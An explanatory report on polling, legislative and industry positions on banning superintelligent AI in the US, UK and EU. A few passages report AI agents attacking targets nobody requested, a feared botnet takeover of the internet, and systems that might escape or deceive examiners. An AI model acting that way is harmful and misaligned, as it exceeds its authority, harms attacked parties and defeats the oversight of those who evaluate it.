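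The AI Policy Institute also wrote and ran its own questionnaire. In the printed order, voters answered fifteen questions about AI before the pairings, about nine of them on safety testing, dangerous uses or loss of control. These questions may have made voters more willing to support any restriction on AI, and certainly gave them practice in thinking about standards. Several described government safety review, but the ban first appeared in the pairings. The institute says it used neutral ordering and balanced wording.

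Sponsorship does not explain the general pattern, however. Quinnipiac and CBS News have no policy to promote, and both found that people prefer slowing development to halting it. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for prohibition, yet only 30% of adults in its survey said nobody should ever build superhuman AI.

A separate problem is how pollsters find their respondents. The AP-NORC poll on the pace of AI used a probability-based panel, for which the pollster picks people at random and invites them to join. The AI Policy Institute used opt-in panels from the company Cint, made up of people who volunteer to take surveys. Volunteers can differ from everyone else in ways that are hard to correct, and some click through the questions without reading them. The institute weighted its sample by gender, race, education, age and 2024 vote, and gave less weight to people who failed attention checks.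 Its published margin of error of 4.2 points covers chance variation but not any remaining difference between volunteers and the public.

The institute defends its method with a test from 2023, when it paid YouGov to ask some of the same questions and got similar results. But YouGov also uses an opt-in panel. YouGov (2026) says it selects members to match a random sample from the government's American Community Survey, then weights them by characteristics such as education, region and past votes. The test shows that two samples of volunteers gave similar answers, but not that a random sample of the public would give the same ones.

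When pollsters asked both kinds of panel whether AI is developing too fast, the results differed modestly, with 64% saying yes in AP-NORC's poll and 71% in YouGov's. An error of that size would not change the outcome of any of the three AI pairings. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) had live interviewers call random telephone numbers in July 2026. If it did the same for its September AI poll, the preference for slowing over stopping does not depend on using volunteer respondents.

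Many of these opinions are also weakly held. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026. Twenty-seven percent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but fewer than one in ten of them named AI as one of their two most important issues. Some may believe nothing can be done about it, and others may have given an answer they had never considered and would not act on.

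Contradictory answers also suggest that support is not firm. Many people in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey supported both an immediate pause and slow development. Bryson Gillette found that among adults who knew least about what AI can already do, a pause was the second most popular approach, yet 39% supported unrestricted development, a larger share than in most other groups. When people rate proposals separately, they can approve of incompatible policies. This is the main reason to prefer forced-choice questions as a guide to what people would accept in practice.

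Forced choices have their own weakness, because people can only pick what the pollster offers. In the June survey, 19% were unsure when choosing between a ban and no regulation, compared with 13% or 14% in the two pairings that included standards. A few voters probably disliked both extremes and would have preferred a policy not on the list.

### Arguments about China and the economy

Most poll questions about a ban omit the arguments that opponents would make in a real campaign. Trump, for instance, argues that slowing down would help China catch up (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Associated Press). Support measured before voters hear such arguments may not last.

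Americans care about competition with China, though how many depends on the question. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 69% agreed that staying ahead of China was important. In AP-NORC's poll the same month, slightly fewer than half called competing with China an extremely or very important goal for the government's approach to AI. Far more said this about keeping AI under human control. Quinnipiac also found that 81% wanted safety to come before innovation, but it did not ask people to rank safety against competition with China.

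Polls that include the argument about foreign competition have still found majorities for caution. The Fox News poll described by Balara is one example. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 69% preferred a focus on safety review and 19% a focus on helping American companies innovate quickly. The question mentioned that some leaders wanted to stay ahead of foreign competitors, but it also mentioned serious national security risks.

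The Program for Public Consultation (2025) at the University of Maryland surveyed 1,202 adults in July and August 2025 and briefed them before asking for their views. It told them that some experts feared highly autonomous AI could become uncontrollable and cause massive harm, and that other experts saw those concerns differently. Many respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation could harm innovation, but majorities of both parties supported five proposals for domestic regulation and a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons. The program's director, Steven Kull, concluded that Americans were wary of government regulation but "clearly more wary of the unconstrained development and use of AI".

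This is good evidence that support for regulation can survive a serious counterargument, but weaker evidence that support for a ban on superintelligence would. The five domestic proposals were regulations, and a treaty against a type of weapon doesn't restrict the rest of the technology. The economic argument is also stronger against a ban on superintelligence than against most safety rules, because a ban would give up all the technology's benefits for as long as it lasted.

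Bryson Gillette did ask about those benefits. Sixty-seven percent thought that solving major scientific challenges was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 59% said the same about competing with other countries. But 66% considered the potential extinction of humanity a good reason *not* to develop it. After these questions, 64% still wanted developers to wait until it was safe or never build it. People can evidently see good reasons to develop the technology and want to delay it anyway. But these respondents had read about both risks and benefits, whereas a well-funded campaign against a ban would present mostly the arguments against it.

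Counterarguments probably reduce support somewhat. In the June survey, 78% chose mandatory standards over no regulation, in a question that mentioned no drawbacks. When the AI Policy Institute described individual proposals along with objections such as red tape, slower innovation and too much government control, 71% supported mandatory safety tests before release, 65% supported a formal safety review and 59% supported government testing for national security risks. These were different policies, so the gaps do not measure the effect of the objections exactly. Measuring that would require two random groups, only one of which heard the objection. The closest to this is YouGov's 2023 polling on the six-month pause, in which support was about the same whether or not the question included a statement of opposition.

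The China argument seems to be most persuasive against international cooperation. The institute asked whether the United States should work with other countries on shared safety standards, and included the objection that adversaries like China would continue developing AI without restrictions. Support fell to 55%, with 26% opposed. In a May 2026 poll by Fox News (2026), 51% wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49% wanted it to act independently. Campaigners for a worldwide ban need a treaty, and on this evidence the public is less united about treaties than about domestic rules.

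A country could also stop on its own, as the Sanders–Casar bill would require during its initial pause. None of these questions covered whether voters would accept an American halt while China continued. That is an obvious objection to the bill, and the one most likely to reduce its support, but the 68% who supported its outline in September were not asked to weigh it.

### Is a demand for proof of safety already a ban?

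Advocates of a ban can reply that the distinction in these polls is false. If developers may not build superintelligence until they prove they can control it, and nobody can currently prove this, then building it is prohibited. On this view, the 82% who want companies to demonstrate control first already support a conditional ban. Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* groups regulation and prohibition together in its title, and reports that about as many people want AI regulated like pharmaceuticals as want slow, heavily regulated development (73%).

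The reply has some merit. The ban in the June survey would also have ended once research had proved that more powerful systems were safe, so "not until they can demonstrate they can control them" and "illegal for the time being" differ partly in tone. Assuming that everyone answered both questions, at least 48% of likely voters agreed with the first and also chose standards over the second. They could consistently have given both answers if they believed that the guardrails described in the survey would provide the required control.

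Polling also suggests that people who avoid the word "ban" would still let the government forbid dangerous systems. Verasight found in July 2026 that 80% of adults supported federal authority to block a risky system, and 89% wanted independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment. A regulator with the authority to block risky systems could keep a superintelligence off the market indefinitely.

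However, most of these measures apply at a later stage than a ban would. Drug regulators allow companies to invent and test a new medicine before seeking approval to sell it. Independent review before deployment would likewise allow a company to build a superintelligence and then submit it for inspection. Supporters of a ban think that would be too late, because the system might escape or deceive its examiners in the laboratory. The statement that 82% agreed with does include the word "build", but support for pharmaceutical-style testing and pre-deployment review cannot be counted as support for a ban in the same way.

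The two policies also differ in who decides. The statement in the June survey required companies to "demonstrate" control, without specifying to whom or how convincingly, while the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence requires a broad scientific consensus and strong public support. A government could accept a company's own test results, allow development to continue almost without interruption, and still claim to have done what the 82% asked. If it insisted on scientific consensus, it might never grant permission. Voters have not been asked how strict the standard of proof should be.

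The reply supports a permanent ban even less. Someone who wants proof of safety before development would, at least in principle, let development go ahead once there is proof. The Sanders–Casar bill would not allow that without a new act of Congress. Advocates can fairly cite the 82% as support for a conditional rule about superintelligence, but not for the bill's permanent prohibition.

A more direct test would ask voters to choose between a ban on only AI smarter than humans and standards that let companies build it under supervision. The AI Policy Institute's question was similar, but its ban covered any improvement on the AI of June 2026. Until a pollster asks the narrower question, the share of Americans who firmly support prohibiting superintelligence remains uncertain, although the 21% and 30% results make a majority unlikely.

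## Where do legislators and governments stand?

Neither the American nor the British government supports a ban on superintelligence, and only a small minority of legislators in either country have publicly endorsed one. Both governments have nonetheless acted on the risks. In 2026 the Trump administration forced a company to withdraw two of its models, and Britain's prime minister proposed an international agreement to keep AI under human control.

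### The United States Congress

Sanders and Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. The bill did not yet have a number, and neither Roll Call nor Cappelletti named any other sponsors. It is unclear how many cosponsors it has gained since then. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

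Wu (2026) reports in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* that progressives in Congress see the ban as a top priority for Congress and for potential Democratic presidential candidates. Other prominent Democrats offered milder proposals that month. On the day of the launch, Representative Ro Khanna of California, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". Governor Wes Moore of Maryland had announced a plan to regulate AI the day before, and Governor Gavin Newsom of California had signed an order to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies. Cappelletti treats both governors as possible candidates in 2028. None of these proposals is a ban, although a politician could support one of them alongside a ban.

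Republican opinion is harder to establish. Neither Roll Call nor Cappelletti quoted a Republican legislator on the bill. Cappelletti thought it unlikely to pass because Republicans control Congress, and Pinsent Masons thought it unlikely to advance because it conflicts with the party's support for AI development. Both judgments are about the party as a whole. Individual Republicans may have said nothing because a bill from two progressives could not pass without Republican votes anyway.

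Less sweeping bills have attracted members of both parties. The closest comparison is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, which would fine violators at least $1 million for each day of a violation. Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists cosponsors for the bill from Connecticut, whose senators are both Democrats, and Tennessee, whose senators are both Republicans. But only one of the 28 members of the Senate Commerce Committee has cosponsored it, and Legisletter lists no progress since the bill went to that committee on 29 September 2025.

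Bills on specific uses of AI also have sponsors from both parties. The law firm Steptoe (2026) lists one by the Democrat Bill Foster and the Republican Pete Sessions that would require federal officials to disclose AI-generated material in their publications. Senators Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Shelley Moore Capito, a Republican, are sponsoring another against AI scams. These bills would do almost nothing about superintelligence, so sponsoring one does not show support for even a mild version of the Sanders–Casar bill.

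Congress has passed little AI regulation of any kind, and the Sanders–Casar bill has fared much the same as proposals that would let development continue. Its slow start is therefore weak evidence of how legislators would respond to a ban if they seriously had to consider one. It would suggest an objection to prohibition in particular if Congress had approved strict safety standards and ignored only the ban.

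### The White House

At the United Nations on 22 September, Trump repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI and described AI as a race that the United States was winning. Roll Call quotes him as saying "whoever wins superintelligence wins". He uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, so he was not necessarily promising to build a system that surpasses all humans. But because he objects to international control of AI, he is very unlikely to negotiate a worldwide ban on its most powerful form. Cappelletti reports that Trump has also resisted calls for more government oversight at home, including from Dario Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI.

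The administration has still intervened against particular models. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes how it did so in June. An executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release, and it expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare calls the result a de facto licensing system, meaning that companies now need something close to permission to release a model.

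Manthorpe writes in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that Washington's decision to cut off access to Anthropic's model Fable caused "a major panic" among AI thinkers outside the United States, who urged their own governments to act.

The government took Anthropic's best models off the market for nearly three weeks in June, so it does not object to coercion in principle. But it used export controls, which govern who may receive a technology. They applied to models Anthropic had already built and did not stop the company from training a more powerful successor in the meantime. A ban on superintelligence would be very different because it would apply before anyone built a dangerous system.

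The administration returned to voluntary measures on 29 September, when Trump announced the self-policing agreement. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, November 2026) reports that officials would not disclose how the June framework worked. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what would lead the government to delay a model, or whether it would ever refuse one permanently.

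Likely voters in the AI Policy Institute's June survey clearly preferred mandatory government review of advanced models to voluntary review. The White House has officially chosen voluntary review, but in June it treated two models more severely than many review systems would.

### Support in the British Parliament

British legislators have left a fuller record, mostly because ControlAI has spent two years asking them to sign things. Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the House of Lords, was leading the effort in July 2026, according to Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*

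ControlAI began with no parliamentary contacts in December 2024. A year later, TechRepublic's *UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls* reported that more than 100 parliamentarians had joined its call for tougher regulation. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* puts the total at 125 after sixteen months, with about three full-time advisers, and ranks the campaign among the fastest in recent British politics. That assessment discloses ties to ControlAI, but Sobel, the Labour MP who later introduced the ban bill, also wrote in July 2026 of a coalition of "over 125 parliamentarians".

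Legislators who sign ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* do not commit themselves to a ban. They agree that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security", and that Britain should deliver on its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". They also endorse specialized AI for its benefits to growth, science and medicine. A legislator who wanted only compulsory safety tests could sign without contradiction. ControlAI does, however, encourage the public to ask their MPs for legislation prohibiting superintelligence.

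Only some of the "parliamentarians" are MPs. In May 2026 the campaign's page named at least 120 different supporters, including 44 MPs, 44 members of the House of Lords and 32 members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Even if all the remaining signatories at the time were MPs, fewer than one in ten of the 650 MPs in the House of Commons had signed the call for regulation.

A letter of 11 September 2026 is much better evidence of support for a ban. In it, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back Sobel's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill and to use Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek an international agreement. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that the signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. Labour's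 John McDonnell, the former Conservative minister Zac Goldsmith, and members of the Liberal Democrats and the Scottish National Party also signed.

Many of ControlAI's supporters in Westminster appear willing to go beyond regulation. By May, 88 MPs and peers had signed the milder statement, and more than 70 signed the letter calling for a ban. They were not all the same people, and ControlAI may have gained supporters over the summer, but Butler, McDonnell, Goldsmith and the former Northern Irish first minister Arlene Foster signed both. If most of the letter's other signatories did too, the campaign lost relatively few of its existing supporters in Parliament by asking for a ban.

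The two houses of Parliament have roughly 1,400 members, and about one in twenty of them backs the letter. A few legislators had asked for a ban before Sobel's bill. In a debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026), one peer urged the government to recognize superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development on British soil and champion an international agreement to prohibit it.

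Sobel introduced the bill on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule (UK Parliament, 2026), which gives a backbench MP, one who is not a minister or party spokesperson, a few minutes to argue for a new law. The procedure does not test how many other MPs would vote for the law. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes that MPs often propose such bills to raise awareness of an issue. The next stage, a second reading, was scheduled for 13 November, but bills like this compete for very little debating time and often get none.

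The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which consists of MPs and peers, has called for a less drastic law that would set mandatory standards. According to Woollacott's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (2026), it wants a new oversight body with real powers over the whole AI supply chain. The committee's call may carry more weight with ministers than a letter, because the government is expected to reply formally to a select committee's recommendations.

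### The British government's response

Ministers had been answering questions about superintelligence for months before the bill. On 26 January 2026, the government said that both the definition of superintelligence and whether anyone could achieve it were matters of debate (Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026)). Eight days later, Berger asked when superintelligence might arrive. Lord Leong replied for the government that some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030, with significant effects on the economy and national security (Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 3rd February 2026* (2026)). In the same debate, he promised to legislate "where necessary", but carefully and "without stifling innovation" (Parallel Parliament's *AI Superintelligence Debate* (2026)).

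Growth remained the priority into the summer. In *Liz Kendall's speech at AI Adoption Summit* (2026), the technology secretary said the government was "determined to win for Britain on AI". Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that peers who asked about AI legislation in July were told about a "regulation for growth" bill and the work of the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models.

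When Sobel presented the ban bill, the government declined to support it. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reports that ministers did not consider it the "right approach" but were "exploring" narrower action on risks to national security. Ministers refused a ban without defending the existing rules as sufficient, which matters for judging the gap between government and public.

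### Burnham's four principles

Burnham went further on 30 November, in evidence to the House of Commons Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) gives the central principle as "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Burnham said AI might soon improve itself without human direction, in ways people could not fully understand or be sure of controlling.

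He wants countries to agree on four principles as part of a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027:

- **Control:** AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- **Transparency:** developers tell governments and the public what they know about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- **Independent checks:** outside experts can verify that developers are managing the risks.
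- **Beneficial use:** developers build AI for purposes such as science and medicine, and keep it away from people who would misuse it.

None of these is a ban or a pause. The control principle could become one if governments enforced it strictly, since a developer that could not guarantee control over a superintelligence would not be allowed to build it. But Burnham did not explain what should happen to a developer that could not give that guarantee. Sobel's bill also addresses the loss of human control. Burnham's other principles, on reporting incidents and checking how companies manage risk, apply to companies that continue to develop AI. Burnham described all four principles as the start of a conversation.

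The prime minister chose international standards and independent evaluation, but the warnings behind the announcement were stronger than that policy. Self (2026), in *Burnham*, quotes a letter to the prime minister from Henry de Zoete, the AI Security Institute's director, and Nate Burnikell, its director of research. They stressed that they were highly uncertain, but saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. They also thought clear signs of AI rapidly improving itself might appear only once the process was under way. Campaigners make the same two points when they argue for prohibiting superintelligence in advance.

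Burnham's approach to AI had nonetheless changed considerably in a few months. Shortly before he took office, AI was not a priority for him or his team, according to Manthorpe's reporting at the time. By the end of November, Burnham had promised to put it at the top of the G20 agenda and was setting up a Cabinet committee on it, which he would chair.

*Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes a transcript in which the prime minister credited the change to the AI Security Institute, conversations with other leaders, and AI companies, some of which had told him that intervention was needed. He also cited a sharp rise in cyberattacks. The National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Byrne, a Labour MP, noted that a recent parliamentary report on AI safety had already set out many of the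 same principles.

The ban campaign may also have had some influence. Sobel and the September letter writers had both asked Burnham to use the G20 presidency to seek an international agreement, and he now plans to do so. He has adopted much of their description of the danger, but not the prohibition they wanted in the agreement.

### The European Union and Germany

The European Union regulates advanced AI but does not prohibit superintelligence. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some uses of AI, including some forms of social scoring. It also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, about the same threshold at which the Sanders–Casar bill would impose a pause.

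ControlAI asks more of politicians in Germany than in Britain. The German version of its *Campaign Statement* calls for an international "trust but verify" regime to prohibit superintelligence, so politicians who sign it endorse a ban. The supporters ControlAI named in April 2026 included Matthias David Mieves. The campaign seemed to be at an early stage, since the statement still said that "Canada" should negotiate the agreement, presumably because it was adapted from a Canadian version.

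### Comparing legislators with the public

The polls on superintelligence surveyed adults or voters, and none included a comparable sample of legislators, legislative staff or officials answering the same questions. There is therefore no congressional figure to compare with, for example, the 64% of the public who want a conditional ban. A comparison would require a survey of these groups, preferably anonymous, that uses the same wording and offers a choice between a ban and mandatory standards.

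Signatures and cosponsorships are a poor substitute for a poll because they count only people who come forward, while a poll gets an answer from everyone in the sample, including those who have barely thought about AI. Most of the roughly 1,330 British legislators who did not sign the September letter have not stated a position. Some surely oppose a ban, but others may never have read the letter or may avoid signing letters. Public support would also look tiny if researchers measured it by counting the people who had written to their MP about superintelligence.

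Holding office also discourages people from signing. British ministers must publicly support government policy or resign, so none of them could have endorsed Sobel's bill once the government had rejected it. That rule no longer applied to the 15 former ministers who signed. American legislators have more freedom, but they may also hesitate to cosponsor a bill that their party's leaders oppose or that comes from the other party. The public record could therefore leave out a good deal of private sympathy for a ban.

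The record can also make support look stronger than it is. A legislator risks little by signing when the bill has almost no chance of passing, and may do so to please constituents or to press the government for milder rules. In July, Sobel wrote that a call for action on superintelligence would "compel the government to reckon with the threats on our doorstep". Some who signed in September may have wanted that pressure more than the prohibition itself, and would face a harder decision if the government put a ban to a vote.

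Trump and Burnham can direct what their governments do, so their speeches matter more than signatures from legislators without office. But both spoke in general terms, and neither said what he would do if a company were about to build a system it could not control. The June action against Anthropic's models suggests that an official's decisions in a particular case may be considerably stricter than the government's announced policy.

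## Where do technology leaders and AI researchers stand?

Technology leaders and AI researchers disagree about how far to restrain AI. In September 2026 the leaders of four of the largest AI laboratories called for slower development, but none asked for a ban. Some investors reject even a slowdown. Support for a ban comes from senior scientists, most of them outside the companies, and from a small number of the companies' employees.

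### Investors who oppose new restraints

Marc Andreessen, one of Silicon Valley's best-known investors, rejected the idea of slowing AI well before anyone in Congress proposed a ban. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he argued that any delay would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented.

David Sacks, an investor and former Trump official, objects that a slowdown would let America's adversaries catch up. He also suspects the large laboratories of seeking regulatory capture, which means shaping the rules to favor themselves over their competitors. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that on 12 September Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they refused, Sacks wrote, their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season trick.

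These two objections are hard to combine, because if slowing down would give China the lead, it would do so whether the companies acted voluntarily or under a law. The dare makes more sense as a test of the companies' sincerity than as a policy. Neither objection assumes that superintelligence would be safe, so someone could believe the campaigners' warnings and still agree with Sacks.

### Company leaders who ask for oversight

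In a June 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory third-party testing and wrote that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of AI models that present unacceptable risks, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models*.

On 12 September Amodei went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies had to improve their models more slowly, for two reasons. First, AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and progress had sped up drastically since about the summer. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

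The essay proposed three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators:** each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. **Coordination among democracies:** companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult.
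3. **Global coordination:** democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Leaders of three rival laboratories backed the essay within nine hours. Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to "pace the frontier", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes a reply in which Altman also promised to admit independent evaluators on the same terms as Anthropic. In an interview released the same day, Altman said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

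Amodei explicitly distinguishes pacing, which is a slowdown, from a halt to training or technical progress. He hopes to gain a year or two for safety research before models reach critical levels of capability. He would limit the slowdown by companies in democracies to their lead over China, because otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them. The ban in the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence has no such limit.

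By November Amodei had rejected stopping or pausing AI development, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the technology will bring great benefits, and that it can be built safely. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Supporters of a ban disagree mainly with the last reason. Amodei thinks careful developers can make the risks very small, while the campaigners think nobody knows how to control a superintelligence. Anthropic would decide for itself when to stop, and a company whose business depends on building AI has a strong incentive to conclude that it can do so safely. The heads of Britain's AI Security Institute, who have no product to sell, were much less confident in current safety techniques.

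### The appeal to the United Nations

Altman and Amodei addressed the UN Security Council on 23 September, the day Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) quotes Altman as warning, "We could lose control of the future to AI". Amodei told the council that AI could be a risk to all of humanity if people managed it poorly. Clément Delangue, who runs the AI company Hugging Face, also spoke.

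Amodei and Altman's requests were much milder than their warnings. Amodei asked countries to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing. Altman wanted international standards, fast and accurate reports of incidents, and secure channels for sharing them, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). A government could grant all of these requests without stopping any company from trying to build a superintelligence.

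ABC News also points out that both companies had released new models since first calling for pacing less than two weeks earlier. The proposal allows releases once a company has taken enough time over safety, so these releases are consistent with it. But neither company had said how much slower it would go, which makes the proposal difficult to test. Altman told the council that OpenAI had slowed down unilaterally in the past and would do so again.

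Six days later, six AI companies signed President Trump's voluntary accord, which also covers board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The executives who met Trump included Musk, Amodei, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Google's Sundar Pichai and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), Basu summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Amodei describes the accord more favorably, as support for steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry.

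### The bill Anthropic circulated in Congress

Anthropic's draft legislation gives a more precise idea of what a company would accept. On 16 October 2026, Politico published the confidential text, which Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that the bill would not require the people who evaluate AI models to have a license, would let the government block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and would override some state laws.

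Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main AI bill already before Congress. The draft gave up licensing, which would have let the government turn away evaluators who were incompetent or too close to the companies. In June, Amodei's position was that "unacceptable risks" were enough to justify blocking a model. The draft seemed to retreat from that by requiring the risks to be imminent.

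Anthropic's draft differs from a ban most in who bears the burden of proof. Under the 2025 Statement, nobody may build a superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe, whereas Anthropic's draft would let a company go ahead unless the government proved that disaster was close. The government would find that hard to prove in time if clear signs of AI rapidly improving itself appear only once the process is under way, as the leaders of the AI Security Institute fear.

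Anthropic responded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. In the November essay, Amodei wrote that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. He also wrote that companies that complied with it should still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with both points but calls Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate". Criticism may therefore have strengthened the company's public position. The October draft may also have been only what Anthropic thought a Republican Congress might pass, rather than its ideal law.

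### Employees who go further than their employers

Many employees share the fear of losing control. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which calls on the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. It does not yet call for a slowdown. Senior leaders also signed, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao.

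The signatories' comments suggest why so many of them looked to governments. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" in which nobody was willing to stop alone. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

Jacob Coxon, an AI researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. "They are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives," Coxon said. Coxon also said that many people in the industry privately feared superhuman systems could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

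Common Dreams names several researchers who supported the warning. Evan Hubinger, who helps lead Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI do what people intend), estimated a more than 10% chance that AI would kill all humans within ten years, but considered the risk from present models low. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, said Coxon was right that many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI called the pace of development "frankly terrifying" and thought no single company or country could solve the problem. Jonathan Richard Schwarz, another former DeepMind scientist, complained instead about the concentration of power in the laboratories.

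None of the four asked for a ban in these remarks. Hubinger still worked at Anthropic, so researchers who believe that AI might kill everyone evidently don't always leave the industry or oppose its work. Some stay because they think they can make the technology safer, as Turner did for years.

A few current employees endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill, and Associated Press' *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quotes two of them. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, thought superintelligence could turn out either very well or very badly, and objected to the gamble. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, expected the current path to most likely end in catastrophe for humanity. Scholz called a ban a positive change "for the foreseeable future", which is closer to a conditional ban than to the bill's permanent one.

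It is hard to know how many of their colleagues agree. Employees who endorse a bill to outlaw their employer's goal could damage their careers, so some supporters may keep quiet. But safety staff probably worry more than the average employee, and they are overrepresented among those who speak out. More than a thousand people signed the July statement, but senior management supported it and its demands were much weaker.

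### Senior scientists

The scientists who signed the 2025 Statement, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, are more eminent than the employees who endorsed the bill, and freer to speak. But Bengio and Russell both treat the prohibition as setting conditions to meet before superintelligence is built. In Hardin's press release for the statement, Bengio says that to "safely advance toward superintelligence," scientists must first learn to design systems that are incapable of harming people, and the public must have a stronger say.

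Some of the famous signatories are not AI experts, including the Nobel laureates Frank Wilczek and John Mather, who are physicists, and the economist Daron Acemoğlu. Their signatures show that concern extends well beyond computer science, but add little to the technical case. Leading AI researchers also disagree with one another. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's highest honor, the Turing Award, with Hinton and Bengio, has repeatedly dismissed predictions that AI will wipe out humanity.

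The Statement's organizers have not rejected the milder proposals. Speaking for the Future of Life Institute after the UN meetings, Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed the calls for pacing and coordination but said the urgency of the situation required practical solutions. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has written about AI risk for years, more bluntly compared the September plan to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometers per hour while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, and advised stopping the car.

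### Surveys of experts and the public

Surveys are a better guide than petitions to what the profession as a whole thinks. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares the views of 5,410 American adults with those of 1,013 AI experts in the United States, whom Pew found through AI conference programs. Both groups answered between August and October 2024. Fifty-six percent of the experts, but only 17% of the public, expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years.

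Pew found that the public and the experts barely differed on regulation, with 58% of the public and 56% of the experts worrying more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far. An expert's optimism about AI is therefore a poor guide to their views on regulating it. Pew did not ask about a ban on superintelligence, but someone who expects AI to cure diseases can still want strict rules, or even a ban, if they think ordinary AI will provide most of the benefits.

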